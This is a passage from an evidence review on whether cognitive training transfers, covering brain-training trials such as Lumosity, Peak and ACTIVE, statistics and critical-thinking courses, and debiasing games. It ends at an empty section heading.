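School is the strongest evidence that general ability can be raised. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that each extra year of education raises IQ by about one to five points. Sala and colleagues call the effect of education on general ability modest, and argue that a few weeks of training are unlikely to do more than years of school. That is a good argument against short programmes, but several extra years of school could add up to a large gain. It is less clear whether pupils become better at thinking in general or learn many separate skills that raise their scores on intelligence tests. Only a general improvement would help much with a task that used none of those skills.

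### Do some programmes work, or work for some people?

Studies of brain training have produced conflicting results. In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala argue that most of this variation is noise, whereas many researchers think it arises because some programmes work and others don't. They illustrate their argument with an example from a statistics textbook by Schmidt and Hunter, which uses 30 studies of whether people who like their jobs are more committed to their employers. The correlations range from −0.10 to 0.56, and 19 of the 30 are statistically significant. The results also seem to follow patterns that are easy to invent a theory for. For example, 83% of the studies in large organisations found a significant link, compared with 50% in small ones.

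Schmidt and Hunter generated all 30 results on a computer. The true correlation was always 0.33, the samples averaged 40 people, and the computer assigned organisation size at random, so the patterns were due to chance.

Most brain-training studies are too small to reliably detect a modest effect. Sala and colleagues found that the typical study had about 20 people per group. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect only if the effect is 0.8 or 0.9 standard deviations, which is implausibly large for a few weeks of practice. Detecting an effect of 0.3 with the same reliability would take about 175 people per group, and almost no study had that many. Even if training does nothing, about one comparison in twenty will look like a success by chance, and people are most likely to hear about those.

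Green and 47 other researchers in the field published a more hopeful paper in 2019. They assume that each type of training is different and should therefore have its own pattern of effects. On this view, averaging the effects of n-back, chess and video games is about as informative as averaging the effects of all medicines. They argue that researchers should instead work out which mental process each programme changes and which people benefit.

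Gobet and Sala reply that whether programmes differ in their effects is an empirical question that has already been answered with data. Once they account for chance and the type of control group, they find almost no variation in far transfer. This reply is strong for the types of programme they analysed but weaker for individuals, because people in a study can differ in ways that its average doesn't show.

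However, if training does not make anyone's other abilities worse, an average near zero also limits how many people can benefit much, because there are no losses to cancel out the gains. An average of 0.03 could mean that one person in ten gains 0.3 and the rest gain nothing, but not that half the people gain 0.3.

It would be difficult to find that one person in ten. *The Role of Inhibitory Control in Moderating Working Memory Training Transfer* (2026) describes one such attempt, a trial that tested whether transfer depends on how well people can suppress distractions and impulses. The researchers enrolled 100 older adults for 51 remote sessions over three months, and 73 completed the study. If about 350 people are needed to detect an average effect of 0.3, about 1,400 are needed to detect a difference of 0.3 between the effects in two equal subgroups. A trial with 73 people can suggest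 who might benefit, but confirming it would require a much larger trial.

### Trials of commercial brain games

Sala and colleagues did not analyse commercial brain-training packages separately, because they found no suitable meta-analysis. The evidence on these products comes from individual trials.

Owen and colleagues published one of the largest trials of brain training, *Putting Brain Training to the Test*, in 2010. More than 11,000 people trained online for six weeks. One group practised reasoning and planning, another practised a wider mix of memory, attention and other tasks, and a control group looked up the answers to obscure questions. People improved at the tasks they practised, but the gains did not carry over to untrained tests, even closely related ones. Such a large trial would have detected quite small effects. The main objection is that the researchers asked for only ten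 minutes of training a day, three days a week.

Lumos Labs, which sells the brain-training program Lumosity, got a better result in 2015. People in its trial did either Lumosity's exercises or crossword puzzles for about 15 minutes a day, at least five days a week, for ten weeks. The Lumosity group improved more on a combined score from several mental tests, with an effect size of 0.255. The trial's large size, randomisation and active control group are good reasons to take the result seriously.

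But the trial's design and dropout rate could have inflated the result. According to the registry entry on Syfrah, a clinical trials site, participants had to have used Lumosity on at least three days in the week after signing up for it. They had come for brain training, so the half who were given crosswords had good reason to expect less improvement and to try less hard. An active control group is supposed to prevent such differences. Many people also dropped out. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Enhancing Cognitive Abilities With Comprehensive Training*, another copy of the entry, lists 11,470 participants, but the main analysis covered only 4,715.

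The combined score is also a problem because gains on tests that resemble the games can raise it even if nothing else improves. The effect of 0.255 is close to the 0.24 that Sala and colleagues found for near transfer with active controls, so near transfer could explain the result without any change in general ability.

In 2016, Lumos Labs was fined $2 million for deceptive advertising, including claims that Lumosity leads to success at school and work. The following year, Kable and colleagues published an independent trial of Lumosity in young adults. As Fortune (2017) reported, 64 people played Lumosity games for 30 minutes a day for ten weeks, 64 played ordinary online video games, and a third group did nothing. All three groups, even the one that did nothing, did better on the mental tests the second time, so the improvement probably came from having taken the tests before. Lumosity had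 no effect on decision-making or brain activity, according to the Society for Neuroscience's *Brain Training No Better Than Video Games at Improving Brain Function* (2017).

This conflicts with the 2015 result less than it seems to. With 64 people per group, a trial can reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation, twice what Lumos Labs reported. Kable and colleagues' trial is good evidence that Lumosity does not greatly improve decisions, but it was too small to show whether Lumosity slightly improves test scores.

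A more recent trial tested a rival app called Peak. In *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* (2025), 103 healthy people over 60 used either Peak or a website of card and board games for at least 15 minutes a day over three months. The Peak users got better at all the games they trained on, but did no better than the others on tests of memory, speed, attention or word-finding. They also did no better at n-back, although two of Peak's games are versions of it. This may be because Peak's daily workout picks six of its 48 games at random, so each game comes up only about once every eight days. That might be too little practice to help with a similar test.

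Lumos Labs has since run another trial of its own. The registration, *Brain Response to an Intervention Using Guided, At-Home Technology for the Mind*, lists 816 healthy adults aged 25 to 80 and a completion date of May 2025. The trial compares two digital programmes over 12 weeks. According to Syfrah's copy of the entry, the participants, the investigators and the people assessing the results don't know who has which programme. If the comparison programme is convincing, this blinding fixes the main problem with the 2015 trial.

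However, the trial's main outcome is again a combined score, this time from 12 tests. MedPath's copy of the registration lists separate scores for memory, reasoning, concentration and planning as secondary outcomes. The reasoning and planning scores are the most relevant to far transfer, but they come from short computer tests, which are very different from judging a complicated plan. Lumos Labs sponsors the trial and employs its principal investigator, so replication by an independent team would matter.

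### People with memory problems

People whose abilities have started to decline might have more to gain. Mild cognitive impairment is a stage between normal ageing and dementia, in which people have measurable problems with memory or thinking but can still mostly look after themselves. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults*, published in October 2026, pooled eight randomised trials with 722 people at this stage.

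The reviewers distinguish three kinds of transfer. Near transfer means doing better on a separate test of a trained ability. Far transfer means doing better on a test of an untrained ability, or of overall mental ability. Functional transfer means doing better at everyday tasks, such as handling money or medicines. A memory test therefore counts as near transfer after memory training but as far transfer after attention training. This is more sensible than giving each test a fixed label, but it leaves more to the reviewers' judgement.

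Right after training, the average effect was 0.14 for near transfer and 0.23 for far transfer. It would be surprising if training helped more with untrained abilities than with trained ones, and the far-transfer figure depended on a single trial. Without that trial, it fell to 0.00 (confidence interval −0.26 to 0.25). At least 12 weeks after training, both effects were close to zero. There was too little evidence to draw firm conclusions about everyday tasks.

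All these estimates are very imprecise, and none of the eight trials had a low overall risk of bias. The review gives no good reason to think that training helps these people in general, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

### Speed training and dementia

The most impressive recent result comes from the ACTIVE trial, which began in the late 1990s with more than 2,800 older adults in the United States. One group practised memory strategies, another practised reasoning, a third did speed training, and a control group did no training. In the speed training, people identified an object in the middle of a screen while noticing where another appeared near the edge. The images were shown more briefly as people improved. According to the US National Institutes of Health press release *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia*, people trained twice a week for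 five to six weeks, in sessions of 60 to 75 minutes. Half of them were later randomly assigned to extra "booster" sessions.

In February 2026, researchers reported on 2,021 of these people, using 20 years of records from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. Those who had done speed training with boosters had 25% fewer dementia diagnoses than the control group. Memory training and reasoning training had no significant effect.

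This would be an extraordinary benefit from at most a few dozen hours of practice. It is worth taking seriously because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, and a diagnosis made many years later is unlikely to reflect how hard someone tried on a test. However, three types of training, each with and without boosters, make six comparisons. If none had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one would look significant. Nobody knows how the training would protect people, and no other trial has followed people for as long. Posit Science, which sells the speed exercise, called the result "astonishing" in a press release (2026).

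Even if speed training does delay dementia, that would not show it improves judgement on new tasks. A diagnosis of dementia means someone's abilities have fallen far enough to disrupt daily life. Training could delay that by slowing the decline, without making the person better at reasoning than before. It could also work indirectly, for example by helping people keep driving, and so stay active and see their friends. Physical exercise may also lower the risk of dementia, but few people would expect a month of it to make someone better at finding flaws in an unfamiliar plan.

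The trial also measured people's abilities directly. Speed training improved their mental speed, the ability they had practised, and some of that gain was still there ten years later. But in *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala reviewed ACTIVE and several commercial programmes and found no compelling evidence of far transfer from any of them.

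## Courses in logic, statistics and critical thinking

Unlike brain training, a statistics course gives people specific rules to apply to new problems. One is that a large sample is a better guide than a small one, which is as true of restaurants as of lotteries and drug trials. On the shared-elements account, the rule is itself an element these tasks share, so a person who has learned it once could use it in all of them.

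For a course to improve judgment on new problems, people have to store the rule it teaches in a general form and then notice when it applies. By the 1980s some psychologists doubted that people used general rules of reasoning at all. They thought people had only habits tied to familiar subjects, and their best evidence was a puzzle with four cards.

### The Wason selection task

Peter Wason introduced a puzzle about four cards in 1966. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, B, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to check whether every card with an A has a 4 on its back?

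The answer is the A and the 7. An A without a 4 behind it would break the rule, and so would a 7 with an A behind it. Many people choose the 4, but the rule doesn't say that only As have 4s, so nothing on the back of the 4 could break it. In logic, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so the cases to check are p and not-q.

*The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) reports that only about 20% of people solved the puzzle in one experiment. Yet people have no difficulty when the rule is that any sales receipt over $20 needs a signature on the back. They check the large receipts and the unsigned ones, which is logically the same answer.

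Cheng and Holyoak gave people an abstract rule, that anyone who takes "action A" must first satisfy "precondition P", and about 60% got it right, so familiarity with receipts can't be the whole explanation. They concluded that people have a general scheme for reasoning about permissions, which happens to call for the same checks as logic does. *On the natural selection of reasoning theories* (Cheng and Holyoak, 1989) applies this idea to the drinking age, which you enforce by checking the people who are drinking and the people who are too young.

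In 1986 Cheng, Holyoak, Nisbett and Oliver tested whether teaching could improve people's performance on reasoning puzzles with "if" statements. Lehman and colleagues report that neither an intensive session on the logic of "if" nor an entire logic course helped. A brief lesson on obligations did help, mostly with puzzles that people could interpret as about obligations.

The logic course did not help students with this kind of puzzle, even though they had spent a term on the rule that solves it. But in *Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Graphical and Sentential Logic Teaching*, Stenning (1995) did find significant transfer from undergraduate logic courses to a range of verbal reasoning problems.

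### Twenty-five minutes on sample size

Statistics did better. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught people the law of large numbers, which says that larger random samples tend to resemble the whole population more closely. Some people read a four-page explanation and watched an experimenter draw gumballs from an urn in which 70% were blue. The experimenter drew samples of 1, 4 and 25. The typical error of such a sample is

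typical error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where *p* is the true share of blue gumballs and *n* is the sample size. With *p* at 0.7, that comes to 46 percentage points for a single gumball, 23 for four and 9 for 25.

A second group read three worked examples about things that can be measured objectively, such as sports results. A third group had both kinds of training, a fourth read only a one-sentence definition with a brief example, and a fifth had no training. The full training took about 25 minutes. The 347 participants were adults and high school students from New Jersey.

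Everyone then wrote answers to 15 problems in which sample size mattered. In one, a traveller plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that a man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better. Raters marked whether each answer used any statistical idea and, if so, whether it did so properly. Multiplying the percentage of answers that used a statistical idea by the percentage of those that used it properly gives the share of all answers that were statistically sound.

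| Training | Used a statistical idea | Of those, used it well | Sound answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% | 23% |
| One-sentence definition | 44% | 58% | 25% |
| Explanation and gumballs | 56% | 67% | 37% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% | 35% |
| Both | 64% | 71% | 46% |

Full training doubled the share of sound answers. It helped about equally with problems about obvious chance (slot machines), objective measurements (car repairs) and personal impressions (choosing a college), although the worked examples covered only the second type. In a follow-up with 166 students, Fong and colleagues trained different groups on different types of example. The trained groups used statistical ideas in 72% to 81% of their answers, compared with 53% for the untrained group, and no group did especially well on the type of problem it had practised.

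Trained people also do not seem to have learned to complain about sample size everywhere. On four of the seven problems where that complaint would have been a mistake, they made it no more often than untrained people. On the other three, the increase was fairly small, from about 10% without training to 16% with it.

A more serious limitation is that people took the test immediately after the lesson, and the instructions for trained people said that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems. The hint was not enough by itself, since people who had read only the definition did no better than untrained people. But it made it much easier for the others to notice that the rule applied, and people don't get such a hint outside a laboratory.

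Fong and Nisbett (1991), in *Immediate and Delayed Transfer of Training Effects in Statistical Reasoning*, taught people the rule with examples from one subject, then tested them on that subject or a different one, either immediately or two weeks later. People tested immediately did equally well on both subjects. After two weeks, people did as well as before on the subject they had trained on but worse on the other, though still better than people with no training. Memory tests suggested that they were relying on the rule rather than on remembered examples. If so, they still knew the rule after two weeks but had partly lost the ability to recognize when it applied to unfamiliar material.

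### The telephone survey

The best evidence that a statistics course can affect thinking outside class comes from a phone survey whose purpose was disguised. Fong and colleagues randomly chose 193 men from an introductory statistics course at the University of Michigan. They phoned half of them in the first week of term and half in the last, saying they were conducting a campus survey of opinions on sport. None of the students voiced any suspicion.

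After some genuine opinion questions, the interviewer asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in the second season. A typical non-statistical answer is that the player has stopped trying so hard. A good statistical answer is that the award goes to someone who has just had an exceptional year, and an equally good year rarely follows. The share of students who gave some kind of statistical answer rose from 16% at the start of term to 37% at the end. It rose from 50% to 70% on a similar question about why batting averages of .450 never last beyond the first weeks of a season.

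On Barnett and Ceci's dimensions, this test was far from the classroom, since the students were at home, talking on the phone, with no reason to think about coursework. However, the delay was short and the effect was modest. The share of good statistical answers rose from about 2% to 14% on the rookie question and from 12% to 35% on the batting question, so on each question most students who had just taken a statistics course still did not give one.

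Students did not improve on two other questions. One asked whether the better of two squash players should prefer a one-point or a five-point tie-breaker. (The better player should choose five, because luck matters less over more points.) The other asked them to criticize a large study on whether marriage harms athletes' performance. The researchers had no explanation for these failures. But both of the questions on which students improved asked why an extreme performance didn't last, while the squash question required them to use the law of large numbers to make a choice. Perhaps the students learned something narrower than that law, closer to the idea that extreme performances don't last.

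### Two years of graduate school

A longer education should have larger effects, and different subjects should teach different rules. Lehman and colleagues tested graduate students at Michigan when they arrived and again two years later. One set of questions covered statistics and research methods. In one question, a mayor credits the police chief with a 12% fall in crime, and the student must pick the fact that most weakens this claim (crime fell by 18% in the two most similar cities nearby). Another set covered "if" rules, including the card puzzle and a version about airport officials checking cholera vaccinations.

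The paper reports the Michigan gains only in charts, but the test statistics allow a rough comparison. Dividing each *t* value by the square root of the number of students gives the average change in standard deviations of the individual changes. These figures are not directly comparable with the effect sizes in other studies, which use the standard deviation of scores.

| Field | Students | Statistics and methods | "If" rules |
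|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 24 | 1.10 | 0.47 |
| Medicine | 87 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Law | 77 | 0.13 (not significant) | 0.33 |
| Chemistry | 18 | No significant change | No significant change |

The pattern fits what each field teaches. Psychologists and doctors constantly deal with uncertain evidence and possible confounding causes, and lawyers deal with permissions and obligations, while chemistry students in their first two years do little of either. If graduate school in general or getting older had caused the gains, they would have appeared in every field, as the small gains in verbal reasoning did. Practice at the test doesn't explain the results either, because medical and law students who retook it after about six weeks did no better.

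Students choose their own fields, and those who pick psychology may be readier to learn this kind of reasoning. The evidence on "if" rules is also weaker than that on statistics. In a partial replication at UCLA, first-year and third-year students in the social branches of psychology scored 41% and 64% on statistics and methods, a convincing difference. On "if" rules they scored 33% and 52%. But in the natural-science branches of psychology, third-year students scored lower on "if" rules than first-year students, 36% against 53%, which the researchers treat as chance. The largest of these four groups had only 17 students, so a gap of nearly 20 points is weak evidence.

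Lehman and colleagues concluded that psychologists had rejected the doctrine of formal discipline too quickly. Their results support a limited version of it, in which studying a subject can improve reasoning outside that subject through the particular rules it teaches. Chemistry students did not improve in these kinds of reasoning after two years, although their training is surely as demanding as training in psychology.

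### Courses in critical thinking

Critical-thinking courses cover many such rules together. Abrami and colleagues (2015), in *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically*, pooled 341 effects from experiments and quasi-experiments that used standardised tests of critical thinking. The average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 62nd percentile. Discussion, realistic problems and mentoring all seemed to help. The reviewers concluded that schools and colleges can teach critical thinking, both as a general skill and within particular subjects.

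Huber and Kuncel (2016), in *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?*, estimated that students' critical-thinking skill improves by 0.59 standard deviations over a normal college education. Programmes that emphasised critical thinking did not clearly produce larger gains than ordinary ones, so they doubted that additional general instruction in critical thinking would add much in the long run.

Abrami and colleagues compare students who had a certain kind of teaching with students who did not, usually over a short period. Huber and Kuncel measure how much students change over several years, whatever they study. They have no comparison group of people the same age who stayed out of college, so some of that change could be due to growing up. Both conclusions could be right, because a special course might teach students early what they would have learned in other courses anyway, or its effects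 might fade.

Neither average provides much evidence about transfer, because standardised tests of critical thinking often closely resemble the exercises in critical-thinking classes. The psychologist Daniel Willingham makes this criticism in *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* (American Educator, 2020). He writes that when researchers have tested school programmes on tasks unlike the training, the benefits have been absent, or modest and quick to fade.

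### One course at Florida State

Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026) found much larger effects in a field experiment, *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*. They studied 113 students in a one-semester critical-thinking course and 284 in other introductory philosophy courses at the same university. The course taught five rules, including "don't infer a cause from a correlation alone" and "ignore costs you can't recover".

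Students first met each rule in an easy case. For example, someone eats a chocolate bar, gets acne the next day and blames the chocolate. Nearly everyone sees the mistake, and the class then publicly commits to the rule. For the rest of the semester the teacher mixed in harder cases, such as whether capital punishment works, where students are less inclined to apply it. When they slipped, the teacher reminded them of the easy case. (Studies of shorter programmes against particular biases generally find smaller effects.)

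In the tests, students read a few facts and a conclusion and rated how much reason the facts gave to accept the conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason). The conclusions in the table were all poorly supported, so lower ratings are better. The last column shows ratings from the 94 students who also answered new questions 16 months later. Only 28 of them had taken the course.

| Mistake | Course students, before and after | Other students, before and after | 16 months later, course and other students |
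|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring cause from correlation | 4.34, 2.73 | 4.54, 4.65 | 3.39, 4.98 |
| Ignoring regression to the mean | 4.52, 2.04 | 4.74, 4.96 | 3.18, 4.25 |
| Counting sunk costs | 5.37, 1.41 | 5.53, 5.55 | 1.86, 4.17 |
| Overlooking alternatives | 5.38, 2.24 | 5.38, 5.65 | 2.32, 4.95 |
| Gambler's fallacy | 2.19, 2.15 | 2.30, 2.66 | 1.86, 2.52 |

Four of the five mistakes became much less common. The exception was the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely. The question about it was so easy that students had little room to improve.

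To check whether students had simply become harder to convince, the researchers used two versions of one question. The first presented the argument that a new law in Moldova had worked because crime fell by 3% afterwards. The second added that crime had fallen by only 1% in similar countries without such a law, which makes the conclusion more reasonable. After the course, students rated the first version 2.73 and the second 3.97. They had become much more sceptical of the first argument and only slightly more sceptical of the second. Because the two versions are almost word for word the same, this is good evidence that the students were using the rule.

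The evidence for transfer is weaker than the size of the effects suggests. The end-of-semester test repeated the questions from the start of the semester. The later test had new stories but kept the same format, with one question per mistake. The students' former teacher was also one of the researchers who invited them to take it. Students had chosen their own courses, too, although that can't easily explain why only one group improved so much.

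The claim that effects above 0.80 lasted for 16 months also needs qualification. The published figures for the follow-up sample combine all three rounds of testing, so they partly reflect how well students did right after the course. At 16 months alone, the groups differed by roughly 1.0 standard deviations for causes, 0.6 for regression, 1.3 for sunk costs and 1.5 for alternatives, although the course students in this smaller sample started ahead on sunk costs. These effects are still large for this field, but the sample was small (28 people).

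We can roughly compare studies by their effects on questions about regression to the mean. The effect was 1.42 on the repeated questions at the end of the Florida State course and about 0.6 on new questions 16 months later. Bishop and colleagues calculate effects of 0.48 and 0.42 for the two baseball questions in the Michigan telephone survey. The courses and measures differ, so these figures don't form a proper trend, but they are what we would expect if the benefit shrinks as the test gets further from the lesson.

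Florida State University (2026) announced that the course prompts students to avoid these biases in their "everyday personal and professional lives", but the study didn't observe students in their everyday lives. Watson, in *Thinking Critically About Critical Thinking*, a blog post for teachers, doubts that even students who do well in such a course think critically in real life, and the study can't settle whether they do. A disguised survey like the one at Michigan would be a good next step.

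### Does good thinking depend on knowing the subject?

Willingham thinks critical thinking is mostly specific to a subject, and recommends teaching it separately within history, science and other subjects. One reason is that standards of evidence differ, so a good argument in literary criticism is not a good argument in mathematics. Willingham accepts that some principles hold everywhere, but argues that people who learn them in one setting often don't recognise them in another. Even people who recognise that a principle applies may not know enough to use it. For example, every scientist knows that a control group should match the treated group in all relevant ways, but in an experiment on learning, you have to know a lot about learning to say which ways are relevant.

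The statistics experiments support the point about recognition. Across all the groups in the first experiment by Fong and colleagues, people used statistical ideas in 75% of answers to problems where chance was obvious but only 33% of answers to problems about personal impressions. Training raised the rates for all types of problem but left the gap between them about as wide as before. *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* (Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues, 1983) had already found that people use such ideas more when the role of chance is clear.

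Once people did think of statistics, however, they used it about equally well on every type of problem, and practice with one type helped just as much with the others. Both findings count against a strong version of Willingham's view, in which people have to learn to reason afresh in each subject.

These experiments hardly test whether people need knowledge to *apply* a rule, because everyone knows enough about restaurants, colleges and slot machines. The Moldova question hardly tests this either, because students are told that the countries in the comparison are similar. Deciding which countries are similar enough would be the hard part of judging a real crime policy.

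*Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content* (2025) reports four studies of how adults reason about "if" statements in algebra. People who knew more relevant examples reasoned better, even after the researchers accounted for general knowledge of algebra and skill with everyday "if" statements. Teaching people more examples also improved their reasoning. For example, someone deciding whether *x*² = 9 implies *x* = 3 will probably get it wrong if they don't think of −3, however well they understand the word "if".

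American Educator also cites evidence that neurologists are not good at diagnosing heart problems. They presumably know as much as cardiologists about false positives and base rates, but they lack the cardiologists' knowledge of hearts. I don't expect a general course to supply it, and none of the successful experiments suggests that it would.

### Rules that people already half know

The rules that carried over concern sample size, regression to the mean, comparison groups, obligations, sunk costs and forgone alternatives. Most people already use all of these some of the time. Untrained people in the first experiment by Fong and colleagues gave statistical answers to 42% of the problems. The researchers had avoided problems that nobody answers statistically, and they warn that brief training may work only on problems that some untrained people already answer correctly. The Florida State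 course also relies on what people can already do, since it introduces each rule with a case that students already judge correctly.

Lehman and colleagues suggest that the most teachable rules are those people have partly worked out from daily life. A lesson then extends an idea they already accept to cases where they would not have thought of it. The formal logic of "if" seems to lack this advantage, which may be why a whole course in it did so little to improve performance on the card puzzle. This explanation is plausible but far from proven, given only one clear failure and Stenning's contrary result.

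The successful rules are also short, and most of them warn against a particular kind of bad inference. The tests put all the relevant facts into about a paragraph. A reviewer who had learned to ask "compared with what?" would probably ask it about some AI-written plans, at least where the missing comparison was easy to spot. A concept that people had never used in any form would be harder to teach, because the teacher would have no easy case that everyone already agreed on.

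## Training people to spot particular biases and weak claims

The Florida State course taught five rules over a semester. Other programmes last an hour or two and teach people to recognise a few named errors, or a few signs that a claim is weak. If this training worked on unfamiliar material, it would be a quick way to prepare reviewers.

In 1982 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff sorted training against biases into four levels, which *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (2025) summarises for software designers. Starting with the lightest, they are telling people that a bias exists, explaining how it may affect them, giving each person feedback on their own answers, and training people extensively over a long period. Early attempts had little success. In the 2010s a research agency of the US intelligence services paid for computer games designed to give players personal feedback in a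 single session.

### A detective game and a video

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested the game *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, in which the player looks for a missing neighbour and clears her of a crime. The game targets three biases. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what you already think. The fundamental attribution error is explaining someone's behaviour by their personality when the situation explains it better. The bias blind spot is the belief that you are less biased than other people.

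The game has three levels, and in each one players make decisions that can reveal a bias, such as how to check a suspicion about another character. At the end of the level, experts define the biases and give examples from working life, including intelligence analysts' conclusion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Players estimate how biased their decisions were and then see their actual results. They finish with practice problems and find out immediately whether each answer was right.

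One type of problem concerns a cake that turned out well although the baker used margarine, honey and brown flour instead of the usual ingredients. The informative way to test whether the honey was responsible is to go back to sugar and keep the margarine and brown flour, even though baking another cake with honey feels natural. The game also teaches Wason's four-card puzzle and tells players directly to look for the cards that could break the rule.

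The researchers recruited people in Pittsburgh, gave them a pretest, and randomly assigned them to the game (about an hour) or a half-hour video. The video explained the same biases, showed actors committing them and suggested ways to avoid them, but viewers got no practice or feedback. Participants took a second test immediately afterwards and a third online eight weeks later. Each test used different questions. 243 people finished the first session and 196 took the last test. The table shows the reduction in bias since the pretest, as an effect size.

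| Bias | Game, straight after | Game, 8 weeks later | Video, straight after | Video, 8 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| All three combined | 1.68 | 1.11 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

These effects are large for an hour's training, but they only compare scores before and after it. Morewedge and colleagues had no untrained group to show how much of the gain came from retaking the test. A later evaluation of five debiasing games included a control group that watched a video on an unrelated subject. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet report in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (2021) that even this group was less biased eight weeks later, though it had improved less than the people who played the games.

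The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. The test statistics imply that after eight weeks, players did better than video viewers on confirmation bias by about a third of a standard deviation. The game's effect compared with no training was probably somewhat larger, since the video may have helped too.

A second experiment, with 238 people, used a different game and video about three other biases, including the tendency to judge how likely something is by how typical it looks. This time the video worked almost as well as the game. Twelve weeks later, players' bias scores were 24% below their starting level and viewers' scores were 19% below theirs. Practice and feedback may therefore matter more for some biases than for others.

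The first experiment also tested a limited kind of transfer. The questions covered six forms of confirmation bias, but the game taught only three: the card puzzle, the cake problem, and choosing questions to find out whether someone is an extravert. The untaught forms included guessing the rule behind a set of three numbers. Immediately after the game, players had improved by about 0.8 standard deviations on both the taught and untaught forms. Eight weeks later, the improvement was 0.24 on the taught forms and 0.65 on the untaught ones, although the two did not differ significantly once the researchers adjusted for starting scores.

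Players may have learned a general habit of looking for contrary evidence, though it would be odd for that habit to last better on problems they hadn't been taught. Practice with the tests could also have raised scores on both sets. In any case, all six forms were short questions in one questionnaire, and everyone answering knew it was part of a study.

The researchers also measured how well people could name the bias in a described case. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average score rose from 35 to 69 for viewers of the first video and from 36 to 59 for players. The video taught people to identify biases better than the game did, but was less effective at stopping them from committing biases. Someone who compares courses by asking reviewers to name concepts could easily pick the less effective one.

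### The racing team

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the same game would help people who did not know anyone was testing them for bias. HEC Paris, a business school, offered its graduate students free training to improve their "managerial decision-making ability". All but two of the 318 students on the relevant courses volunteered, and they chose from sessions spread over 20 days. During the same few weeks, different teachers set a business case in an ordinary class. The case was not on the syllabus, and nobody connected it with the game. Only some students had played the game by then.

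In the case, the student runs a motor-racing team and must decide whether to withdraw from a race. Withdrawing is expensive, and racing looks attractive as long as the engine is unlikely to fail. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines failed, with no obvious pattern. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, shows the temperatures of the races without a failure. Only a student who compares the two can see that failure is almost certain in that day's cold weather. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

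After setting aside 26 students who might have known the case, the researchers had 182 trained and 108 untrained students. The wrong choice, to race, attracted 72% of the untrained students and 59% of the trained ones. The gap is 13 percentage points, with a margin of error that runs from about 2 to about 25. Training seems to have changed the decision of about one student in seven, and most trained students still got it wrong. (One version of the article says trained students were 29% less likely to choose racing. Its own percentages give 19%, which is also the figure in the journal's current abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*.)

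Students picked their own training dates, so those who trained early may already have been better decision makers. They scored slightly higher on a short test of whether people think past an obvious wrong answer, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that test, grades and work experience. It also remained among the 50 students who trained within a day of the case, who probably differed little in how organised they were. In this group, 50% of students who trained before the case chose to race, compared with 86% of those who trained after it. These results reasonably answer the objection, although the group was small and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

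The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Of the students who had played up to 11 days before the case, 57% chose to race, compared with 63% of those who had played about six or seven weeks before. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups, but the second had only 57 students, and its nine-point advantage over the untrained students could easily be chance. The data fit a lasting benefit about as well as one that had mostly faded.

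On Barnett and Ceci's dimensions, this is one of the more distant tests of transfer in the literature. The subject changed from corporate fraud to motor racing, the place from a computer laboratory to a classroom, and the format from many short judgments to one long case. The purpose changed less, because students were still doing coursework at their own school and the racing decision was hypothetical.

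It is harder to say what carried over. The students wrote down their reasons, and two raters counted the arguments on each side. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07. They gave slightly more arguments against it (1.23 compared with 1.08), but that difference could be chance. They also made no more use of temperature, the fact that the right answer depends on. So there is little sign that the training helped students find the decisive evidence. It may have made them less inclined to keep adding reasons for the attractive option, which was enough to change some decisions.

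Another possibility is that the game made people more cautious. Withdrawing was both the correct choice and the safe one, and trained students were less confident in whatever they decided. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence did not explain the result, but confidence is different from willingness to take risks. A second version of the case, in which the graphs showed that racing was safe, would have tested whether trained students withdrew even when they shouldn't. The Florida State researchers did something like this with their two versions of the Moldova question. Without such a check, a reviewer who rejects more bad plans after training might just be rejecting more plans overall.

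Korteling and colleagues raise a different objection, that students may have learned only a "trick" for one situation, with no change in how they think generally. Confirmation bias covers how people search for, interpret and remember evidence, whereas the game and the case both concern how people test a hypothesis. They may well be right, but this is a weak objection if the goal is to teach a concept rather than improve a general capacity. If students learn a trick from a story about fraud and use it, unprompted, on a problem about engines, that would be transfer of a concept.

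They also call the effect insubstantial because transfer occurred in "about 19%" of the students, but they misread the figure, which is the relative fall in the share of students who chose wrongly. The study can't show which students benefited. In an article for PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*, the original researchers described the result as a single field experiment that other researchers need to replicate in other domains.

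### One study of transfer out of twelve

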